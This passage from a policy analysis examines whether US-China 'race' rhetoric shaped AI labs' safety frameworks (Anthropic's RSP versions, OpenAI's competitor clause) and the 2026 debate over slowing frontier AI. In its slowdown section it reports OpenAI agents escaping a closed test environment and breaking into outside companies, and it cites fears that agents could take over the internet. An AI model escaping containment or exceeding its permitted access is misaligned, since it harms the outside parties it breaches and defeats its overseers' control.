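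Abiri then tests three assumptions the view depends on: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which is evidence against a durable lead. He also finds that well-designed rules often help innovation, though he notes that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. And he argues that deregulation would spread dangerous capabilities to the adversaries it is supposed to defeat.

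The evidence about short leads can support arguments both for and against racing. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little lasting power by racing ahead. But in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a small lead has less room for caution, so an official could cite the same figures as a reason to hurry.

Few officials take the absolute position that Abiri attacks, that all safeguards should be given up to win the race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, which leaves room for some regulation. Abiri's argument works well against anyone who thinks every safeguard helps China, but a critic who says that a particular rule would cause long delays and prevent little harm needs a separate answer.

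### The order that Trump postponed

In most of these episodes, no decision-maker says that the race changed his mind, but President Trump did in May 2026. He called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the ceremony because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker", as quoted in Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026).

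Trump postponed a federal order with safety provisions and gave the race as his reason. The order was modest. It set out a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release, and it grew out of concern that systems such as Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos could threaten cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

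Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the reason for the delay was not entirely clear, and that some people familiar with the plans said several technology executives could not attend the ceremony. Their absence and the president's doubts about the text may both have contributed.

After a 12-day delay, Trump signed an order on June 2 that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). A CNBC reporter quoted in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) called it a "scaled back, slightly weaker version" of what had been expected. The reporter was comparing the order with expectations, which may have differed from the text Trump declined to sign in May.

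This is still better evidence of influence than a word count from a lobbying paper, because the president connected the argument to a specific decision at the time. It shows a short delay and perhaps a weaker text, but also that a president who talks constantly about winning could sign a request for a month of testing.

In September Trump played down the need to check AI development and said he did not want to cede the edge to China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His remarks gave little indication of what his own staff were working on. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that same week that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

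### Does the talk describe a race or create one?

People who defend race language point to China's stated ambitions and the strength of its AI companies. They think officials who call the competition a race are reporting a fact, and that avoiding the word would mislead the public. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump regards AI leadership as a central part of the competition with China. Trump and his allies dismiss the labs' calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving, and are accused of self-interest in turn.

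Defenders also doubt that the talk changes much in Beijing. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that they commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. If so, American speeches don't provoke China to race, and more restrained language would not persuade it to hold back.

There is good evidence that many of these people believe what they say. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting ahead. Officials who brief reporters are still promoting a message, but if their concern were a pretense, it would be odd to express it so bluntly in private. The Biden administration also imposed chip controls that Nvidia opposed, which is hard to explain if it voiced concern about China as a favor to industry.

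People who speak of a race often have both beliefs and interests that favor doing so, which makes the two motives hard to separate. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. These investments don't show that the essay was a sales pitch, since a sincere believer would make the same ones, and Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers.

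Much of the dispute comes from the word "race". Companies in both countries compete for customers and technical leadership, and both governments want national advantage. Few critics deny this, but they do deny that Beijing is rushing toward AGI in the belief that whoever gets it first will dominate the world. China's goal of leading by 2030 does not refute them, because a country can want to lead an industry without expecting anyone to win for good. The critics' finding that Chinese plans treat AI more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon does not show that the United States lacks a serious competitor.

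A collection of essays from Cambridge University, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warns that talk of an AI race can become self-fulfilling by narrowing political choices. One contributor, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman, shows how domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as geopolitical necessity does, according to a summary from the Bennett School (2026).

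Direct evidence of this effect on China is thin. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is the mechanism that critics fear, but it is one person's account. To confirm it, researchers would need to find Chinese proposals that officials weakened or dropped after the plan appeared, and rule out the chip controls as the cause.

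### How to tell whether an argument changed a decision

Timing is the simplest way to check whether a stated reason could have motivated a decision, and some reasons rely on events that came too late. On his first day in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Trump's adviser David Sacks then said the model showed that the president had been right. Trump may have had China in mind when he revoked the order, but Sacks's statement is no evidence of that, because the model could only justify the decision afterward.

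Drafts would reveal more. A researcher who had the text from before a lobbying meeting, the company's written requests and the final version could check whether the changes matched the requests. The May and June versions of Trump's order would be a good place to start, as would a later draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers. That draft circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even a close match would show only that the company got what it asked for. If its letter raised both China and compliance costs, the researcher would need emails or interviews to learn which argument had persuaded officials.

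Companies sometimes draft official texts themselves. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports that Zuckerberg pitched an AI accord to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping in autumn 2026 and then drafted it. This is strong evidence of access but much weaker evidence of persuasion, since Trump may already have wanted such a document, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing.

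Formal rulemaking is better documented than presidential orders. Federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule, collect comments and explain the final version, so researchers can compare the proposed and final rules against the comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments introduce evidence to regulators, cites earlier work that examined whether comments influenced the use of science in federal emission standards. Researchers could apply the same method to AI rules and record whether each comment mentions China.

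Another approach is to compare similar bills that opponents fought with and without the China argument. Two California bills on frontier AI show why a single pair isn't enough. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, but SB 53 demanded less of developers, which could explain the different result regardless of what anyone said about China. A useful study would need many bills from many states, matched by how much they required and how much money opponents spent. It would also have to account for the possibility that lobbyists save their strongest warnings about China for the bills most likely to pass, which would make the argument look weaker than it is.

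## What American developers wrote into their safety commitments

A developer's safety framework sets out its safety commitments and when they apply, unlike the lobbying papers it writes to persuade officials. If race talk has made American labs less cautious, the change may appear in these frameworks, either as weaker conditions for stopping or as competitor clauses, which let a developer relax a commitment if rivals do not match it. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company can rewrite its own, but they became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI.

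### The promises of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on September 19, 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Each level listed the safeguards needed for models with certain dangerous abilities. A level 3 model, for example, could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training one, Anthropic would have to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them.

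Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. It would test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model set off a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training and investigate. It could resume only if it found the test had been too cautious, or after it had defined the next level and put the safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

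In a footnote to its safety commitments, Anthropic refused to treat the dangers of other companies' language models as an excuse for its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom". But elsewhere it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A foreign rival that was merely ahead would not have met this condition. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions and explain the decision publicly as far as possible.

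OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. It promised not to release a model it still rated high after adding safeguards, and not to keep developing one it still rated critical. An early commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, judged both companies' documents incomplete but found "real and costly commitments" in them.

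### Exceptions for careless competitors

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In a new footnote, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. The 2023 exception applied only if the other party was close to causing a global catastrophe, but the new one could apply to an ordinary company with weak safeguards.

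Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and went further in the February 2025 version. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. The promise doesn't mention competitors, but it would not apply if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible.

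### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework and kept only the top two of its four risk levels, high and critical. Under the new version, models at the high level need sufficient safeguards before release, and models at the critical level also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

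The new version also contained the best-known competitor clause. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it first rigorously confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

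These conditions make it hard for OpenAI to use the clause in response to race talk alone. A speech about Chinese progress does not count as the release of a dangerous system, and OpenAI would have to defend its decision in public. But the third condition is weaker than it looks, because once a dangerous model is available to everyone, a second one may add little to the overall risk. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when the world is already in danger. And if every lab promises only to be safer than the least careful one, a single careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

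Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. That change had no obvious connection with rivals, which suggests that companies loosen their frameworks for several reasons at once.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

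Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firm public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, as described in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists the commitments Anthropic still makes, which depend on its competitors.

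| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None of them will soon have a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| All those with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does |
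| One of them has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In this version, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Neither promise to delay applies unless Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors.

The table doesn't cover a close race against careless rivals, and Anthropic promises no delay in that case. The appendix therefore matches the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a short lead leaves little room for caution. The 2023 promise applied whatever anyone else was doing, whereas the commitments in the appendix depend more on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

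### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, but each developer can use it in a way that leaves them all worse off. Suppose that five labs each add three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 15 percent. Any one of them can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the danger to 12 percent. If all five continue for this reason, the danger stays at 15 percent, although they could remove it by all stopping. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by requiring itself to publish an analysis of its competitors and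 describe its efforts to obtain regulation if it relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are dangerous anyway. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, must both approve.

In a post published with the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that it was high. Second, the political climate was "anti-regulatory". Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. In a report cited in the post, the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

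The third reason does not by itself justify dropping the promise. A company that cannot build a safeguard alone can still refuse to train the model that needs it, which was the point of the original promise. Anthropic must also argue that stopping alone would do more harm than good.

Anthropic emphasized competition more when it spoke to reporters. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. Semafor added that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

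### The dispute over the change

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Defenders answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises. The 2024 footnote supports them. But a company that calls something a commitment and plans its finances around keeping it invites people to rely on it, and should warn them more prominently than in a footnote that it might change.

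The critics object that, under the new text, Anthropic promises strong arguments for safety but now decides for itself which arguments are strong. In a second post, thezvi concluded that this left "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models.

Anthropic made a small concession in April with version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which made it clear that the company remained free to pause in any circumstances. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. By version 3.4, in July, the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. This is a statement of willingness, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

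The same July version narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress constant. Even so, it told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

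The appendix makes this announcement matter less than it once would have. An Anthropic that is about to have a highly capable model must delay only if it is clearly the only developer in that position, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Under the original promise, a similar finding could have stopped training, which gave the company a reason to avoid reaching one. The weaker promise may therefore have made Anthropic more candid about what its models can do.

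The dispute became much more public when Anthropic sold shares on the stock market. On November 18, 2026, the day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion.

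According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, CAIS specifically cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. It also said that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair, because the company announced the February change in a long public post. The breadth of the coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic extended well beyond safety researchers, though signatories who want faster AI presumably had different reasons from those who want it stopped.

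On November 30, Amodei (2026) denied in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He said the company leads by example and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

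On the same day, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, nine months after it had given up its firm promise to hold models back. Amodei said the company might wait longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay came 12 days after the CAIS statement, amid what Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, calls mounting criticism from the AI safety community. That pressure may have influenced the decision more than anything in the written policy.

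### Competitors without a country

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic refers to "competitors" and "other frontier AI developers" and never mentions China. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer". Neither company says in these passages that it is relaxing a safety commitment so that the United States can stay ahead.

Anthropic's documents mention foreign states mostly as a reason for stronger safeguards. When it announced its first policy, Anthropic (2023) warned that terrorists or state actors might use AI to create biological weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy recommends security that could keep even leading states from stealing the most dangerous models. A lab that took this threat seriously would have to spend more on protection before training its next model. Official warnings about China could therefore make a lab both more careful about theft and less willing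 to slow down.

In May 2025, Anthropic promised less protection against foreign spying, even though warnings about China were common in Washington. Its level 3 security standard had already excluded theft by the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and it now excluded theft by any employee whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers of level 3 models did not depend much on theft by such people.

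Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 comes closest to official race language. Anthropic wrote that the policy environment "has shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", while discussion of safety has made little headway in the federal government. This supports the policy route, since a lab that pauses has no assurance that its competitors will do the same without rules that bind them too. But Anthropic did not say why the environment had shifted, and race talk is only one possible cause, along with industry lobbying and a general dislike of regulation.

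Company leaders are more direct outside these commitments. In his November essay, Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". When Meta announced its framework in February 2025, it argued that releasing models openly was essential to American technological leadership and national security. The contrast is sharpest at OpenAI, which referred to China throughout its advice to the White House and a month later wrote a competitor clause that named no country.

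One explanation for the difference is that the companies invoke China to persuade officials but worry more about other American labs. This fits what the executives told reporters in February 2026. Another is that a safety framework has to work as a general rule. "Competitor" already covers a Chinese lab, and a company might leave out the country's name for diplomatic or legal reasons even if China was its main concern. The texts alone don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that developers did not openly copy official race language into their safety commitments.

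### Why matching dates prove little

If official talk had changed the frameworks in some less visible way, the changes should at least follow the talk. The record is mixed.

| Date | Change in a framework | Official language and policy around that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause, with an exception for emergencies | The first chip controls are almost a year old |
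| October 2024 | Anthropic adds its footnote on careless developers | President Biden is still in office |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its safeguards depend partly on other developers | Trump has revoked Biden's AI order; Vance warns against excessive regulation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | The administration halts H20 sales to China |
| July 2025 | Anthropic makes no change | The White House publishes *Winning the Race* |
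| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause | The administration has just opened the way for H200 sales to China |

Anthropic added its competitor footnote before the Trump administration took office, and OpenAI added its clause three months before the Action Plan, so the plan cannot have caused either, though earlier race talk might have. Anthropic left its policy unchanged for seven months after the plan appeared, then made its largest retreat just after the US government had relaxed its chip policy toward China. This timing doesn't rule out a delayed effect, since a company may take months to rewrite such a document.

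A closer match in timing would not prove much either. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and officials talked about the race often. If they made one prominent statement a month, every revision would fall within a month of some statement, even if the statements had no influence on the company.

Statistical methods help little here because there are so few companies and they influence one another. Anthropic hoped that other labs would copy its policy, and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Exceptions can spread the same way, so if three labs adopt competitor clauses, all three may be responding to Washington, or two may have followed the first.

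Anthropic was also under several other pressures in February 2026. Two weeks before it dropped the promise, it had reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for AI research, and the old policy was about to become harder to keep. American competitors were releasing strong models, Congress had passed no general safety law, and the company would sell shares to the public nine months later. Any of these pressures could have led to the same decision.

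Internal records could separate these causes better than dates can. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If the papers for the February 2026 decision covered Chinese labs or the administration's views on competition, that would be evidence of influence. The case for influence would be much weaker if they covered only OpenAI and Google.

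## The slowdown dispute of 2026 as a test

Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. The heads of several competing labs agreed with him, and President Trump called their concerns a hoax. Official talk of winning the race stayed much the same while the labs changed their position, so the dispute gives some idea of how closely such talk is connected to the labs' willingness to slow down.

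If race talk simply makes developers unwilling to slow down, the labs should have kept opposing a slowdown throughout 2026. Race talk might instead affect which kinds of slowing they accept. On their own, they would then take only steps that put them at little competitive disadvantage, and they would make larger sacrifices depend on what the government or China did. This narrower claim is harder to test, because labs that feared only one another would also want rules that bound everyone.

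### From "untenable" to a request for brakes

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to enforce a deal with them. At this point the simple claim fits well, since the head of a leading lab was giving much the same reason for speed as the White House.

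On June 4, Anthropic changed its position and became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Within a week, Amodei was also arguing that the government should have the power to stop a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

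The official message does not explain the change. Only two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed his cybersecurity order because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. But Anthropic wanted a mechanism that would let everyone stop together and was not offering to stop on its own, as the narrower claim would lead us to expect.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI startup Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. Previously a leading advocate of fast development, he now said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

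### The employees' statement

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

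The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from an outside party, and did not want a pause.

They also acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", a phrase that covers both American and Chinese competitors. According to Axios, Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher and one of the signatories, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

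Several of the labs' leaders signed the statement along with employees, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. So the statement is better evidence of what the labs' leaders were willing to ask for in public than of pressure from their employees.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face breach had persuaded him that agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire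 internet.

He also explained why he had seen little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. Researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then, so a lab would not have known what to do with the extra time. By 2026 he thought that another year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

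1. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

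Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting in outside evaluators. This is valuable because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without some way of checking it, but a lab can let evaluators in without slowing down. The two steps that would limit speed depend on other people. Antitrust law is an obvious obstacle to coordination between companies, and Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

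All of this fits the narrower claim, as does Amodei's assurance that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor "the United States' lead in AI". He was disputing how fast American labs had to go to stay ahead of China, not the official goal of staying ahead.

His change of mind was also smaller than it looked. In January he had rejected a *substantial* slowdown, and in September he promised that progress would "still seem fast". He still doubted that authoritarian governments would keep a deal, but he no longer concluded that democracies therefore could not slow down either.

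### Trump and Sacks reply

Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed, according to Garekar. Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not, and Trump took his side. During a live phone call with Huang at a conference on September 14, Trump called the labs' concerns "a hoax". He said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

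Garekar observes that Trump "spoke louder" as the idea of a slowdown spread, which makes the weeks after September 12 a better test than the rest of the year. If official race talk directly discourages developers from slowing down, they should have retreated from the idea when the president sharply increased such talk. Instead, OpenAI paused training again that month, and in November Anthropic put off training its next model.

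Trump's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the formal models. Later in September he said that the labs wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a long lead leaves more room for caution. Yet Amodei wanted to slow down even though he believed the lead was short, and Trump did not want to even though he believed it was long. The most likely explanation is that they disagreed about the danger. The 2013 model doesn't allow for such a disagreement, because every team in it knows the chance that a careless winner will cause a disaster.

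David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, gave a more careful answer on September 13. He wrote that if a lab's unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported its decision, "but stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would protect established labs from newer rivals, and said fear of lawsuits was part of the motive.

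Sacks was right that a lab needs nobody's permission to slow down alone. But the labs were asking to slow down together, and for that they needed legal protection or a law that bound them all. Sacks objected to this joint slowdown, even though it would hurt a lab less than the solo slowdown he approved of. Official opposition like this can make a slowdown less likely without changing any developer's opinion of China. It would have the same effect if it came from a general dislike of regulation.

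### The hotline and the accord

The administration was more flexible in practice than Trump's language suggested. When Chinese leader Xi Jinping came to Washington in late September, Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers and to coordinate on keeping the technology safe. The two governments would set up a hotline for reporting incidents, a step Amodei later applauded. That same week, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

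Although a hotline does not itself slow anyone down, it might help with a mutual slowdown later, because each government would learn whether the other reports its failures honestly.

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mark Zuckerberg had drafted. According to Amodei, it advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his own plan. So two weeks after Trump dismissed the labs' fears, his White House took up the part of Amodei's plan that would not slow development. Because the accord was voluntary, the signatories did not have to accept any limit on the pace of development.

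### When Washington stopped two models

By then the administration had already banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a step that might never be expected of a government bent on winning. It imposed the ban in June because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The ban lasted a couple of weeks according to Garekar and several weeks according to Nolan. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after deciding that the model had abilities like those that had worried them in Anthropic's.

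Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so the White House used export control law, which was meant to hold China back, to stop Anthropic, one of the leading American labs. In the same month, Trump signed his order on voluntary government reviews of new models.

Officials can want American labs to build powerful models quickly and still want to decide who may use them. Containment framing encourages them to restrict access. If a model is a strategic asset that could help an enemy break into American computers, keeping it off the market protects the country. Victory framing gives officials a reason to hurry its release. The June ban shows that officials can put containment first, at least for a few weeks and when the danger is a cyberattack.

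The ban is weaker evidence that Washington would slow AI development, because it restricted the use of finished models, and the reports do not suggest that Anthropic had to stop training new ones. But it may have influenced what the labs asked for afterward. In July, Nolan described the administration as restricting frontier models "with few rules or transparency". A company that has just lost access to its own market without warning has a commercial reason to want published standards, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

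### The second essay and the condition for stopping

The political setting had changed by the time Amodei published the second part of his essay on November 30. Johnson reported that Democrats had won the midterm elections during a backlash against AI, and that Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Amodei now addressed Congress more than the White House. A lab that expects new rules has less to lose by proposing them, so the second part is a less clean test of the effect of official race talk than the first.

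Amodei proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require a risk assessment whenever such a company started to train a model or use it internally, and independent testers could block both training and release. It would also require embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a lab could use a much stronger model to improve the next one, and it would ban models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Johnson notes that Amodei was also open to limiting the computing power that labs spend on AI research, but preferred to block unsafe models because this would reward labs for making them safer.

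Amodei still rejected a pause, but said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. Unlike the policy Anthropic adopted in February, this condition doesn't depend on what competitors do. Read literally, it commits Anthropic to stop even if Chinese labs continue.

But the condition is very demanding. A lab could discover that its newest model was dangerous, or that its safety research had fallen years behind, and still believe that safe AI was possible in principle. Anthropic would also be the only judge of what it believed. The condition attached to its current delay, satisfactory progress by January, is more practical.

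OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each increase. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they discussed AI competition from commercial, national and human perspectives, and wrote that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". National rivalry was still one of their reasons to build, but they proposed limits despite it.

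### What companies have actually slowed

Statements about slowing down far outnumbered delays in 2026, and government officials imposed two of the delays.

| When | Developer | What it delayed or stopped | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A few weeks | US government |
| Summer | OpenAI | Full release of GPT-5.6 | Unclear | US government |
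| July | OpenAI | Training, after the Hugging Face breach | Unclear | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | 11 days or less | OpenAI |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse safeguards improve | Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

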